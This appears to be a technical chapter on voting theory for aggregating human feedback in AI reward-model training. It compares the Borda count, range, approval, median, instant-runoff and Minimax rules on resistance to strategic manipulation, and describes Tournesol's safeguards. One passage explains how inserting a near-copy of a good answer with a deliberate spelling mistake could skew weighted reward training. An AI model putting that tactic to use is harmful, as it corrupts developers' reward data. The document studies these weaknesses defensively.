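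Because standard reward model training ranks answers as a Borda count would, the number of paraphrases can change which answer gets the highest reward. If the developer in the running example collects comparisons for every pair, and raters can't tell versions of A apart, A overtakes B once there are four versions of A, as in the count above. As the number of paraphrases grows, A's lead approaches 0.41, the lead it would have if raters compared only A and B.

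One argument for counting every paraphrase is that it compares an answer with what the model usually writes, which shows whether the answer would improve on the model's current behaviour. But the rewards then change whenever the developer changes the sampling settings, even if the raters' preferences stay the same. Counting every paraphrase also lets people manipulate the scores by adding answers to the dataset, or several versions of one model to a leaderboard.

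Procaccia and colleagues define what it would mean for training to be robust to near-copies. Take any set of answers and any tolerance δ above zero. There must be a distance ε, also above zero, such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one has only two small effects:

- The new answer and the one it resembles get rewards within δ of each other.
- The reward of every answer already in the set changes by at most δ.

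The definition applies when the true share of raters who prefer each answer is known for every pair. With less data, adding a near-copy can provide useful new comparisons, so the rewards may rightly change.

Standard training fails this test even for exact copies. Copying a losing answer can change which of its rivals wins. The proof in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* uses three groups of raters whose majorities form a cycle: 64% of choices favour a over b, 64% favour b over c, and 55% favour c over a. Each answer's score is the sum of its win rates, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, so a scores 1.59, b 1.50 and c 1.41. Adding a copy of c, the answer in last place, puts b in the lead. Since b beats c more often than a does, b rises to 2.14 and a only to 2.04.

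A developer can easily handle exact copies by merging them and pooling their comparisons. Merging near-copies requires a similarity cut-off, and a tiny edit that moves an answer across it can still make the rewards jump. Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't give each answer a single score, has a similar weakness. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect its underlying voting rule, but near-copies can, no matter how similar they are.

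### Weighting answers by the space they represent

The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose is to give less weight to answers in crowded areas. It has three steps.

1. Turn each answer into a point in space, using an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text's content.
2. Give each answer y a weight w(y), equal to the share of the whole space that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the sample.
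3. Multiply each pair's term in the Bradley–Terry loss by the weights of both answers.

The resulting rewards rank each answer x by its weighted win rate, Σ_y w(y) P(x, y), so a cluster of paraphrases counts about as much as one answer.

The paper illustrates the weights with a unit square that has answers at three of its corners. The answer at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a neighbour at (0.9, 1) reduces that to 0.025, and the neighbour gets about 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original answer alone, and the increase would be smaller if the two were closer together. The uneven split does little harm, because near-copies should win and lose against the same rivals.

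The proof that this method is robust assumes that each rater values similar answers similarly and chooses between them almost at random. A2, the clumsy copy from the start of this section, breaks that assumption because every rater prefers A to it. Suppose the four original answers each represent a quarter of the space, and A and A2 divide A's quarter equally. If raters can't tell A from A2, A's weighted win rate stays at 67.5% and B's at 72.5%. But if all five raters choose A over A2, A's rate rises to 73.75% and A overtakes B despite the weights. Someone could attempt this by copying a good answer and adding one obvious spelling mistake, which barely changes the embedding but makes the copy lose almost every comparison with the original.

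In a small test, Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest when extra near-copies were added. With the weights, the averages stayed roughly the same after the near-copies were added. The test shows that the problem can persist in a neural network trained on text, where each answer appears in only one comparison. However, the researchers designed the test to show the effect, and it used a single prompt and no human raters. They say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in real datasets.

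The results also depend on how the developer measures similarity. As Halpern and colleagues put it, with these weights the developer no longer has to find duplicates but has to specify when two answers count as close. Two answers that differ only in whether they call a drug safe or unsafe may have similar embeddings, and the method would then reduce the weight of both, although they give opposite advice. The same answer in two languages may count as two distinct ones. The developer also has to define the whole space in which answers are compared. The Paris test used a high-dimensional cube and gave similar results with other choices, but much of such a cube may correspond to no text that anyone would write, and those empty regions still affect the weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) use a different weighting scheme.

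## How exaggerated scores change a range vote

Range voting resists copied options because each option's total depends only on its own scores, but this also makes it easy to mark down a rival. In the running example, B has 41 points and A has 38. Rater 1, who truly gives A 10, B 7, C 3 and D 0, can lower B to 3 and C to 2, and A then wins by 38 to 37. Lowering C isn't needed for the win, but it keeps the four answers in Rater 1's true order.

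The next table shows what happens if the raters go further and, one after another, give 10 to their favourite and 0 to everything else.

| Ballots | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 38 | 41 | 16 | 2 | B |
| Rater 1 exaggerates | 38 | 34 | 13 | 2 | A |
| Rater 4 also exaggerates | 30 | 34 | 11 | 2 | B |
| Rater 2 also exaggerates | 30 | 27 | 8 | 2 | A |
| Rater 3 also exaggerates | 30 | 20 | 5 | 2 | A |
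| Rater 5 also exaggerates | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | A |

When both camps buried each other's favourite in the Borda count, C won. In the range vote, lowering the scores of A and B gives C no extra points, so C stays far behind. The raters' average sincere score for the winner is 0.6 points lower with A than with B, and would be 5 points lower with C.

### Why the best scores are at the ends of the scale

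Write u(x) for how much a rater benefits if x wins, and s(x) for the score the rater gives x. Suppose that each point by which the rater scores x above y adds p(x, y) to the chance that x wins instead of y. Compared with not voting, the ballot's expected benefit is

Σ p(x, y) × (s(x) − s(y)) × (u(x) − u(y)),

summed over all pairs of options. Collecting the terms that contain s(x) gives s(x) × g(x), where

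g(x) = Σ_y p(x, y) × (u(x) − u(y)).

The rater's own scores don't appear in g(x), so each extra point for x has the same effect as the one before. If extra points help the rater, the best score is 10, and if they hurt, it is 0. A middle score is best only when g(x) is zero, and then every score is equally good.

Suppose Rater 1's sincere scores measure the benefit. Suppose also that, compared with a close race between A and C, one between A and B is six times as likely and one between B and C is twice as likely. Then g(A) = 6 × 3 + 1 × 7 = 25, so A gets 10. g(B) = 6 × (−3) + 2 × 4 = −10 and g(C) = −15, so both get 0. If a close race between B and C became five times as likely as one between A and C, g(B) would rise to 2 and B's best score would jump from 0 to 10, although Rater 1 likes B no better. Only the relative chances of close races matter, so the argument holds even if a single ballot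 almost never changes the result.

Even a rater who knows nothing about the other raters should exaggerate. If every close race is equally likely, g(x) is positive exactly when the rater's benefit from x is above their average benefit across all the options. The first four raters would then give 10 to both A and B, and Rater 5 would give 10 to B and C. B would win with 50 points to A's 40. In a Borda count, an equally uninformed rater does best by ranking the options sincerely.

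### When a middle score is better

The derivation assumes that the rater cares only about which option wins, that ties among three or more options are too rare to matter, and that every extra point adds the same chance of changing the winner. The last assumption is reasonable with many raters, because one ballot then changes the totals little compared with the rater's uncertainty about them, but it can fail with few raters.

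Suppose Rater 1 prefers A to B and B to C, and three other raters have given A 18 points, B 25 and C 23. The fifth rater will give A, B and C either 10, 5 and 0 points or 0, 5 and 10. Rater 1 gives A 10 and C 0. If Rater 1 gives B 5, A wins in the first case and B wins in the second. If Rater 1 gave B 10, B would beat A in the first case by 40 to 38. If Rater 1 gave B 0, C would beat B in the second case by 33 to 30. Across the two cases, giving B 5 is therefore strictly better for Rater 1 than giving it 0 or 10.

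*Preference Intensity Representation* (2014) proves a general result about exaggeration in large elections but notes that it doesn't hold for small electorates. Many AI datasets have only three to five raters per item, so extreme scores aren't always the best strategy for those raters. A finer scale may still make little difference, since *Overstating* (2010) finds that although voters in small electorates no longer need to exaggerate, offering them more grades doesn't significantly change which options can win.

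### How range voting turns into approval voting

If every rater uses only 0 and 10, range voting becomes approval voting. More generally, *Preference Intensity Representation* shows that two rules that add up points have equivalent strategic outcomes in a large election if their extremal ballots are the same up to a change of scale. An extremal ballot is one that doesn't treat all options alike and isn't a mixture of other permitted ballots. Range voting and approval voting meet this condition.

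Rater 1's sincere ballot shows why intermediate scores have no advantage over extreme ones. It is a weighted average of three extreme ballots, with 30% of the weight on one that gives 10 only to A, 40% on one that gives 10 only to A and B, and 30% on one that gives 10 only to A, B and C. Because the expected benefit is linear in the scores, the sincere ballot's expected benefit is the same weighted average of the extreme ballots' expected benefits, so at least one extreme ballot must be at least as good.

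The rater still has to decide where to draw the line between 10 and 0. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, derives a simple rule from a model in which each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. For two options to tie, these errors must cancel the gap between them. As the electorate grows, a tie between the two leaders becomes far more likely than any other tie that involves the leader, and ties among three options become negligible. A rater then needs to know only the expected winner and its main rival:

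- Approve every option you prefer to the expected winner.
- Approve the expected winner only if you prefer it to its main rival.
- Approve nothing else.

In the running example, suppose each of the five raters stands for thousands of like-minded people. Sincere scores make B the expected winner and A its rival, so the first three groups approve only A and the other two approve only B. A leads by three groups to two. If everyone expects A to win next time, Rater 5's group approves B, C and D, because it prefers all three to A. This raises the group's range-voting score for D from a sincere 2 to a 10. A still wins, and nobody has a reason to change their ballot again.

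A is also the Condorcet winner, which follows from Laslier's rule. Under that rule, voters who prefer the winner to its main rival approve the winner, and all other voters approve the rival, so the winner must beat the rival by a majority. The voters who approve a third option are those who prefer it to the winner. They are also a minority, because the third option has fewer approvals than the rival.

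This proof requires voters to share correct expectations about the top two options. Laslier notes an earlier example in which repeated polls keep voters changing their ballots even though a Condorcet winner exists. He also cites work on small approval elections, where, in equilibrium, the Condorcet winner can lose or voters can cast insincere ballots.

### How much harm exaggeration does

Critics of range voting object that honest raters lose influence to those who exaggerate. Rater 1's sincere ballot gives A a 3-point lead over B. An exaggerated ballot gives A a 10-point lead, as much as three and a third honest raters with the same opinion. Someone who sincerely sees a 1-point difference can multiply their influence by ten, while Rater 5, who already scores B at 10 and A at 0, cannot exaggerate any further. Exaggeration therefore helps raters with weak preferences the most, which undermines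 the main reason for collecting scores.

Critics add that exaggerating takes less thought than burying a rival in a Borda count, because anyone can see that a 0 hurts more than a 7. The result then partly depends on who was willing to exaggerate. A wins by 38 to 20 if only the first three raters exaggerate, and B wins by 41 to 30 if only the other two do. Approval voting limits everyone to the extreme scores, but it doesn't remove the need for strategy. Laslier reports Niemi's 1984 complaint that approval voting "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically".

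Defenders reply that exaggeration does limited damage, and that a rater never has to score another option above their favourite. The formula for g(x) supports the second claim, because every term is zero or positive when x is the rater's favourite. In the earlier Borda example of compromising, a rater whose true order was C, B, D, A had to rank B above C to keep A from winning. Under range voting, the same rater could give both B and C a 10.

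Electowiki's *Score voting*, a page on a wiki about voting methods, overstates the point by saying that raters never have an incentive to reverse a preference. If Rater 1 thinks the close race will be either A against B or C against D, with equal chances, the best ballot gives 10 to A and C and 0 to B and D. This ranks C above B, although Rater 1 prefers B to C. Such reversals require at least four options and unusual expectations, and Laslier's large-electorate rule never produces them.

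Exaggeration can also elect an option that most raters like least. Take nine raters:

- Three give X 10, Y 8 and Z 0.
- Two give X 8, Y 10 and Z 0.
- Four give Z 10 and the others 0.

X wins with 46 points to Y's 44 and Z's 40. If everyone gives points only to their favourite, Z wins with 40 to X's 30 and Y's 20, though five of the nine voters put it last. The first two groups could prevent this by giving 10 to both X and Y. But X and Y would then tie, and each group would again be tempted to lower its score for the other's favourite.

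The number of raters who must exaggerate to change a result depends on the margin. Electowiki describes an election in which 51 people give P 100 and Q 90, while 49 give P 0 and Q 100. Q wins with an average of 94.9 to P's 51, and supporters of range voting regard Q as the better choice for the group. For P to win, 49 of its 51 supporters would have to lower Q to 0, whereas one rater was enough in the running example.

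Even when a defensible answer still wins, exaggerated scores can remove information that AI training needs about the other answers. A reward model fitted by squared error to the final row of the exaggeration table would learn rewards of 6 for A, 4 for B and 0 for both C and D, even though all five raters prefer C to D.

### What medians and trimmed means protect

Stretching each rater's scores to fill the scale does not protect against exaggeration, because a ballot of 10, 0, 0 and 0 already fills it. Two common alternatives replace the mean with the median or with a trimmed mean, which here drops each answer's highest and lowest scores and averages the remaining three.

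| Rule | Sincere scores | Rater 1 gives B 0 | Rater 4 gives A 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | B wins, 8.2 to 7.6 | A wins, 7.6 to 6.8 | B wins, 8.2 to 6.0 |
| Trimmed mean | A wins, 9.3 to 8.0 | A wins, 9.3 to 8.0 | B wins, 8.0 to 6.7 |
| Median | A wins, 10 to 7 | A wins, 10 to 7 | A wins, 10 to 7 |

Neither the trimmed mean nor the median for B changes when Rater 1 lowers B's score to 0. The trimmed mean discards the 0, and the median stays at 7 because Rater 1's score was already at or below 7. But Rater 4 can still change the result under the trimmed mean by giving A a 0. Rater 5 already gives A a sincere 0, and the trimmed mean discards only one low score, so the other 0 counts. The result under the median stays the same even with both zeros.

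If raters want the final score to match their own view, using the median instead of the mean removes their incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a rater thinks a prompt deserves 6 for harm and the others give it 2, 3, 4 and 7. An honest 6 produces a mean of 4.4, and an exaggerated 10 raises the mean to 5.2, closer to the rater's view. The median is 4 either way. A rater who misreports can only push the median further from their own view or leave it where it is.

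Raters who want one answer to beat another can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose a rater honestly gives X 7 and Y 4, while the others give X 5, 6, 9 and 9 and Y 5, 8, 8 and 9. Y wins with a median of 8 to X's 7. If the rater raises X to 10, X's median rises to 9 and X wins. According to Electowiki, strategic voting also tends to leave many options with the same median. With an odd number of raters who use only 0 and 10, every median is 0 or 10, so any two answers that each get a 10 from most raters will tie. Majority judgment, a voting method based on medians, replaces the numbers with words and adds a tie-breaking rule.

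The median and the trimmed mean protect the result from exaggerated scores by ignoring scores that may be sincere. Rater 5's objection to A helps B win under the mean, but the other two methods treat it the same way whether it is sincere or sabotage. In Electowiki's example, P wins with a median score of 100 to 90, although 49 of the 100 people give it a 0.

A developer with many raters can trim less. If the developer removes the 10 highest and 10 lowest scores for each option in that example, Q still wins by 94.9 to 51.3. But this trimming can fully discard at most 10 low scores, whoever gives them. More trimming protects against larger coalitions but also discards the scores of larger minorities, and a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether they came from a coalition or a minority.

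### How Tournesol limits each contributor

Tournesol, a project run by a Swiss association, asks volunteers which YouTube videos deserve wider recommendation. Anyone can join, so the project has to handle fake accounts as well as exaggeration. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that combines the judgements. Contributors compare two videos at a time on a scale from −10 to 10, and a generalised Bradley–Terry model turns each person's comparisons into scores for the videos they judged. The software then adjusts the scores to a common scale, using as a reference up to 100 of the most active contributors who have enough trust.

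Before combining the scores, the software decides how much each person's judgement counts. Contributors with an email address from a domain that doesn't hand out accounts freely, such as the World Health Organization's, start with full trust. Others can gain trust when existing members vouch for them, but nobody's trust can exceed 1, however many people vouch for them. A private rating counts half as much as a public one. People without trust still get some weight, but for each video, the total weight given to contributors beyond their trust can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the weight that comes from trust. If 30 fully trusted people rate a video publicly, thousands of fake accounts can together add no more weight than five of those trusted people.

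The rule for combining scores also limits how hard each person can pull on the result. In its simplest form, it chooses the value m that minimises

m² / (2L) + Σᵢ wᵢ × |m − xᵢ|,

where xᵢ is contributor i's score and wᵢ is their voting weight. The sum on its own would give a weighted median. A contributor whose score is above m pulls it upward with a force of wᵢ, whether the score is slightly above or far above, so making it more extreme adds nothing. The first term pulls m back toward zero, and more strongly the further away it is. Tournesol sets L at 0.1, which means that one contributor with full weight can move a video's score by at most 0.1 in this step. That is no more than 10 points on the public scale, which runs from −100 to 100.

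Tournesol aims for roughly the 20th percentile rather than the median, to favour videos with broad approval over those that half the community loves and the other half hates. Low scores should therefore have four times the weight of high ones. (The formula printed in *Solidago* has these two weights the wrong way round.) The extra weight on low scores gives a dissatisfied minority much more say than a median would, but it gives the same advantage to a group that marks a video down strategically.

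These limits reduce accuracy. The score of a video with few ratings stays close to zero even if everyone who has seen it thinks it is excellent. Hoang and colleagues simulated untrustworthy users who scored videos against the general preference of the others. Tighter limits made the results more resilient to these users, but less accurate when most users were trustworthy. The researchers assumed that everyone who started with full trust deserved it, so they didn't test what happens if an attacker gets hold of institutional email accounts.

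Tournesol has used the software since September 2023. A year later, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, so each video appeared in about 11 comparisons on average. In 2026, the project updated its browser extension on 7 May and was still appealing for "a very large panel of citizens". The extension had 1,968 users on Firefox, which excludes people who use other browsers or only the website.

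## Comparing voting rules on resistance to manipulation

In the running example, the Borda count and range voting both elect B. Approval voting does too if raters approve every answer they score above their own average. Under all three rules, raters who prefer A can make it win by misreporting. Rater 1 can do this alone under the Borda count or range voting. Under approval voting, B has five approvals and A has four, so Rater 1 can force only a tie by withdrawing approval from B. A second rater has to do the same for A to win.

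Most research compares these rules with two others. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places until one remains. Minimax counts, for each option, how many raters prefer each rival to it, and takes the largest count. The option whose largest count is smallest wins. The largest count is 2 for A, 3 for B and 5 for both C and D, so A wins. A also wins under instant runoff, because three of the five raters put it first. Raters 4 and 5 can't change either result, whatever they report.

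But the order can also be reversed. Suppose nine raters rank X, Y and Z:

- Four rank them X, Y, Z.
- Three rank them Z, Y, X.
- Two rank them Y, Z, X.

Instant runoff removes Y, and Z then beats X by 5 to 4. If two of the first four raters put Y first instead, X is removed and Y beats Z by 6 to 3, a result all four prefer to Z winning. Under the Borda count, Y wins with 11 points to 8 each for X and Z, and no group of raters can get a result they all prefer by changing their rankings. X's supporters could rank Y last, but every point Y lost would go to Z, putting Z ahead of X.

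One rule would be clearly safer than another if raters could manipulate it only in cases where they could manipulate the other too. The two examples show that neither the Borda count nor instant runoff is safer than the other in this sense. Researchers have also applied such a case-by-case test to rules that award points only to the top few places, either equally or in Borda-like steps. With one exception, the test gave no meaningful ordering of these rules by safety.

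Most comparisons use averages. Researchers measure how often a coalition could gain by manipulating the vote, how many members it needs, how much they must know about the other ballots, or how far it can move the result. Each average depends on which preferences the researchers assume are common.

### How often a coalition could gain

Green-Armytage compared eight rules by simulation, starting each election with sincere ballots. For every losing option, a program checked whether the voters who preferred it to the winner could elect it by changing their ballots together. The preferences came from three sources:

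- **Issue positions.** The program placed voters and options at random in a space with four issues, and voters preferred the options nearest to them.
- **American ratings.** Survey respondents rated politicians from 0 to 100 between 1968 and 2008, and each set of four politicians became an imaginary election.
- **Random rankings.** Every ranking was equally likely for every voter, an assumption called impartial culture.

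The table shows the share of four-option elections in which a coalition could gain.

| Rule | Issue positions, 99 voters | American ratings | Random rankings, 9 voters | Random rankings, 99 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 70.2% | 77.8% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Range voting | 71.6% | 80.5% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Approval voting | 66.7% | 78.6% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| Minimax | 32.9% | 41.3% | 55.9% | 98.7% |
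| Instant runoff | 7.0% | 7.9% | 26.4% | 33.0% |

Coombs, which repeatedly removes the option with the most last-place rankings, belongs with the first three rules, at 66.2% for issue positions and 90.3% for the American ratings. In *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, Durand (2015) used other simulated populations and real experiments, and also found the Borda count, range voting and approval voting particularly manipulable and instant runoff very resistant.

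When rankings are random, nearly every rule looks very vulnerable to manipulation in a large election, because support is almost evenly balanced and the winner's lead is tiny compared with the number of voters who would prefer someone else. Real preferences are rarely so balanced, so the first two columns are a better guide for large groups of raters.

Instant runoff resists manipulation well because a coalition can't take first places away from a popular winner. If a Condorcet winner is the first choice of more than a third of voters, it can't have the fewest first places while three or more options remain, and it wins by majority once only two remain. The voters who put it first have no reason to help another option win. Other voters gain nothing by ranking it lower, because their ballots weren't counting for it anyway.

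Most of the successful manipulations are simple. Green-Armytage also tested a plan in which everyone who prefers a challenger to the sincere winner puts the challenger at the top of their ballot and the sincere winner at the bottom. Averaged over the three sources, this worked in 97% of the manipulable Borda elections, practically all the manipulable range and approval elections, and only 67% of the manipulable instant-runoff elections. In many of the remaining instant-runoff elections, the coalition probably has to help a weak option survive so that the coalition's favourite faces an easy opponent in the last round.

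These percentages measure how often a coalition could manipulate the result, assuming it may include almost half the voters, knows every ballot, and faces no response from the other side. In practice, manipulation can backfire if the other side also misreports. When both sides did so in the running example, A's supporters ended up with C under the Borda count.

### Options that enter or leave

Green-Armytage also measured how often a candidate who couldn't win could get a result they preferred by entering or leaving the race. All voters were sincere, and their preferences were based on positions on issues. With two candidates running and one considering entry, that candidate could gain by entering in 1.5% of Borda elections. With 35 considering entry, at least one could gain in 13.9% of Borda elections, compared with 1.0% under Minimax and 0.4% under instant runoff. This fits the earlier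 examples, in which adding a copy of A changed the Borda winner.

Under instant runoff, some losing candidate could gain by withdrawing in 6.0% of simulated elections with five candidates and 64.0% with 35. Under the Borda count and Minimax, the share stayed below 3%. Someone who controls a long list of options could therefore do more to manipulate the result under instant runoff by deleting options than by adding them. The simulations did not include range and approval voting because neither is open to this kind of manipulation if voters judge each candidate against everyone who might run.

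### Resistance and the quality of honest results

A rule can resist manipulation by ignoring most of what voters say. In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) therefore measured how often each of 54 rules left no coalition able to gain by voting insincerely, and how often sincere ballots elected the option with the highest total benefit to voters. Their largest source was a German survey in which people rated politicians from −5 to 5, which yielded 126,637 three-option elections.

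| Rule | A coalition could gain | Sincere ballots elect the highest-rated option |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, scores as given | 81.9% | 100% |
| Range voting, scores stretched to fill the scale | 29.7% | 95.5% |
| Approval voting | 28.1% | 95.4% |
| Borda count | 37.7% | 95.4% |
| Minimax | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| Instant runoff | 2.0% | 94.5% |
| One ballot drawn at random decides | 0% | 51.8% |

Range voting gets a perfect score in the last column by definition, because it elects the option with the highest total rating and the survey ratings are also the measure of benefit. If one person's 3 doesn't mean the same as another's, its advantage over the other rules may disappear.

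Stretching each voter's scores to fill the whole scale makes range voting much less manipulable, because a coalition no longer gains influence by using more of the scale than honest voters do. With three options, its members can only exaggerate the middle score.

The two surveys disagree about whether the Borda count is more manipulable than range voting. In Green-Armytage's simulations, which also stretched the scores, the American ratings with three options gave 55.3% for the Borda count and 58.7% for range voting, while the German ratings put the Borda count 8 points above range voting. By this measure, the two rules differ much less from each other than either does from instant runoff.

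Choosing instant runoff over the Borda count lowers quality under honest voting by about 1 percentage point and reduces the share of manipulable elections by about 36 points. Green-Armytage and colleagues prefer a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant runoff. This rule resists manipulation as well as instant runoff does and raises quality under honest voting to 95.2%. They also say that range voting might be the most attractive rule where people can assume honesty, as when close friends choose a restaurant.

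### Why checking for a Condorcet winner helps

A developer can add the same check to the Borda count or range voting by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and applying the original rule otherwise. In the German data, this lowers the share of manipulable elections from 37.7% to 23.1% for the Borda count, and from 81.9% to 29.2% for range voting with unstretched scores.

Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that the check never makes a rule more vulnerable to manipulation if, under that rule, a majority that knows the other ballots can elect any option it likes. The Borda count, range voting, approval voting and instant runoff all meet this condition.

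1. No majority prefers another option to A, because that majority could have elected it.
2. No other option can therefore be the Condorcet winner, so A still wins after the check is added.
3. The voters who prefer some option B to A are not a majority. They already rank B above A, so they can't make B beat A head to head or become the Condorcet winner.
4. They couldn't elect B under the original rule either, so they can't elect it under the combined one.

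In a 2015 thesis, Durand showed that if voters' preferences are independent, or meet a weaker condition, every rule in a broad class has a counterpart that uses only rankings, elects Condorcet winners and is no more manipulable. A developer who cares only about this kind of resistance therefore has no reason to collect scores.

But the first step of the proof also shows that an election counts as manipulable whenever a rule elects one option although a majority prefers another, because that majority could have forced a change. In the Pell Grant example, range voting with honest scores overrules a majority whose preference is weak. Someone who chose range voting because it can do this would see the result as a success, but the Condorcet check would remove it together with the opportunity to manipulate.

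### How much agreement makes a rule safe

*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) explains this resilience with a deliberately simple model, the perturbed culture. Each voter adopts one fixed ranking, say A, B, C, D, with probability θ, and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Durand compares it to a physics model of magnets that is unrealistic about microscopic details but explains abrupt changes at a larger scale.

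Here too there is a sharp threshold. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost always change the result if θ is below it, and almost never if θ is above it. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) finds this threshold for all the standard rules that use rankings.

For the Borda count with m options, suppose a coalition wants B to beat A. Its members are the half of the random voters who prefer B to A, or a share (1 − θ)/2 of all voters. By ranking B first and A last, each gives B a lead of m − 1 points. The other random voters put A ahead by (m + 1)/3 points on average, and those with the fixed ranking put it ahead by 1. The coalition can overturn A's lead if

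(1 − θ)/2 × [(m − 1) − (m + 1)/3] > θ,

which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(m + 1). The threshold is 40% with four options and 73% with ten. It rises because each extra option lets the coalition push A further below B, while the voters with the fixed ranking still put A only one place ahead.

Under Minimax, the same coalition can rank A below C to weaken A against C. But A keeps the support of everyone who prefers it to both B and C, which is θ + (1 − θ)/3 of the voters. B's support against A can't exceed the coalition's share, (1 − θ)/2. A is safe when the first share is larger, which happens when θ is above 1/7 (about 14%), however many options there are.

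Under instant runoff, any θ above zero is enough. When k options remain, θ + (1 − θ)/k of the voters rank A first among them, which is more than the average of 1/k. A therefore never has the fewest first-place votes, and the voters who rank it first won't join a coalition against it.

Durand tested the thresholds on 11,215 sets of rankings derived from Netflix users' film ratings and 10,044 derived from 162 American elections, with 3 to 11 options each. Coalitions could gain from manipulation much less often in the election data than in the film data. In both, the thresholds predicted well how the rules ranked on resistance to manipulation, with a few exceptions such as Coombs. In the film data, coalitions could gain under instant runoff in less than 12% of cases for every number of options, while under the Borda count they could gain more often as options were added. The model does not cover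 range or approval voting because it has no scores.

This suggests that prompts with one widely preferred answer are fairly safe under many rules, and that the choice of rule matters most for disputed prompts. However, all of these elections had at least 1,000 voters. The thresholds describe what happens as the number of voters grows, so we can infer little from them about a prompt judged by five raters.

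### How many members a coalition needs

On another measure, the Borda count does well. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, compare rules that award points by place, assuming random rankings. In that setting, coalitions can almost always manipulate a large election under nearly all of these rules, so frequency barely separates them. Pritchard and Slinko instead divide the winner's average lead over the runner-up by the most that one voter can take off it. With n voters, the result is close to

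(E × σ / d) × √n.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the points on one ballot, and d is the largest change one voter can make to the lead. E is the average lead in standardised units, which is 0.845 for four options. A Borda ballot with four options awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so σ is about 1.12. A voter who sincerely ranks the runner-up just above the winner can change the lead by 2 points, so d = 2. With 10,000 voters, the coalition needs about 0.845 × 1.12 / 2 × 100, or 47 members.

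The next table applies the formula to 10,000 voters. In the middle column, every voter must approve exactly half the options, rounded down.

| Options | Borda count | Approve exactly half | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 49 | 49 |
| 4 | 47 | 42 | 37 |
| 5 | 35 | 37 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 28 | 17 |

Pritchard and Slinko prove that in large electorates, the Borda count requires the largest manipulating coalitions of any positional scoring rule when there are three or four options. They prove the same of approving exactly half the options when there are five or more. Their result doesn't cover ordinary approval voting, because voters can approve as many options as they like. It also doesn't cover range voting, instant runoff or Minimax.

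The Borda count resisted manipulation best, but this is only slightly reassuring because a coalition of 47 people is less than half a percent of 10,000. However, random rankings produce unusually close results, so a real coalition would often have to be larger.

The definition of coalition size also affects how the rules compare. Pritchard and Slinko first planned to average the size of the smallest successful coalition over all manipulable elections. They dropped this measure because it grows without limit as a rule approaches one that counts only last places. Under such rules, ranking the winner last can make a third option win, and preventing that can take a huge number of extra coalition members. They therefore counted only the votes needed to close the gap between the top two.

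### What one rater can do with little information

In the coalition studies, manipulators are assumed to know every ballot. Holliday and colleagues' neural networks, by contrast, each cast one ballot and had only limited information. The elections had 3 to 6 options and were close in size to the groups that judge AI answers. The eight rules were plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count, Minimax and four others that elect Condorcet winners. They did not include range or approval voting.

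Each network received its voter's own preferences and one of six kinds of information about the other voters, such as how many ranked each option first or which option in each pair the majority preferred. It then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers measured how much the voter gained compared with voting sincerely, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst options.

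When voters' preferences were independent or only loosely similar, the larger networks could gain something under all eight rules by knowing only the majority winner of each pair. They gained far more under the Borda count than under instant runoff or Minimax. Knowing the size of each majority helped substantially only against the Borda count and Black's rule, which uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner. Learning to exploit the Borda count also took smaller networks than learning to exploit one of the newer Condorcet rules. With six options, first-place totals alone helped little except against plurality.

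Minimax resisted manipulation better here than in the coalition studies. When voters and options had positions on two issues, even the best networks couldn't gain from manipulating it. Under instant runoff, a network told only who would win if everyone voted sincerely made 30% to 40% of the gain available to a manipulator with full information. The same information was almost useless against Minimax, and using it sometimes left the voter worse off. Overall, Minimax and a related rule called Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight.

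Developers therefore have more reason to choose instant runoff if they are worried about organised groups, and Minimax if they are worried about individual raters in small panels. But Holliday and colleagues tested the networks only against sincere voters, and leave open what would happen if every voter used one.

### How far manipulation can move the result

Fewer studies measure how much damage manipulation can do. Earlier simulations on the same film and election data did. With 11 films, the average number of losing films that a coalition could have elected was 0.3 out of ten under instant runoff and about 8 under the Borda count. Under range and approval voting, a coalition could have elected almost any of them.

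The same simulations measured the worst result a coalition could cause. Under instant runoff, the average loss was at most 2% of the difference in total benefit between the best and worst options, and only its close variants did as well.

These figures assume that one coalition misreports its preferences and everyone else reports sincerely. They don't cover the case where opposing groups both misreport. In the running example, that harmed the raters far less under range voting than under the Borda count. Range voting can therefore make more wrong winners possible and still do less harm in a particular contest.

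### The rules by measure

The final table collects the results for the five rules. Lower numbers are better in every row except honest quality and coalition size. A blank cell means the studies don't cover the rule or don't give a number for it. Range voting uses stretched scores in the first three rows.

| Measure | Borda | Range | Approval | Instant runoff | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coalition could gain: American ratings, 4 options | 77.8% | 80.5% | 78.6% | 7.9% | 41.3% |
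| A coalition could gain: German ratings, 3 options | 37.7% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 2.0% | 15.4% |
| Sincere ballots elect the highest-rated option: German ratings | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Share with the same ranking needed for safety: perturbed culture, 4 options | 40% | | | Any above 0% | 14% |
| Average coalition size: random rankings, 10,000 voters, 4 options | 47 | | | | |
| A loser could gain by entering: issue positions, 35 possible entrants | 13.9% | | | 0.4% | 1.0% |
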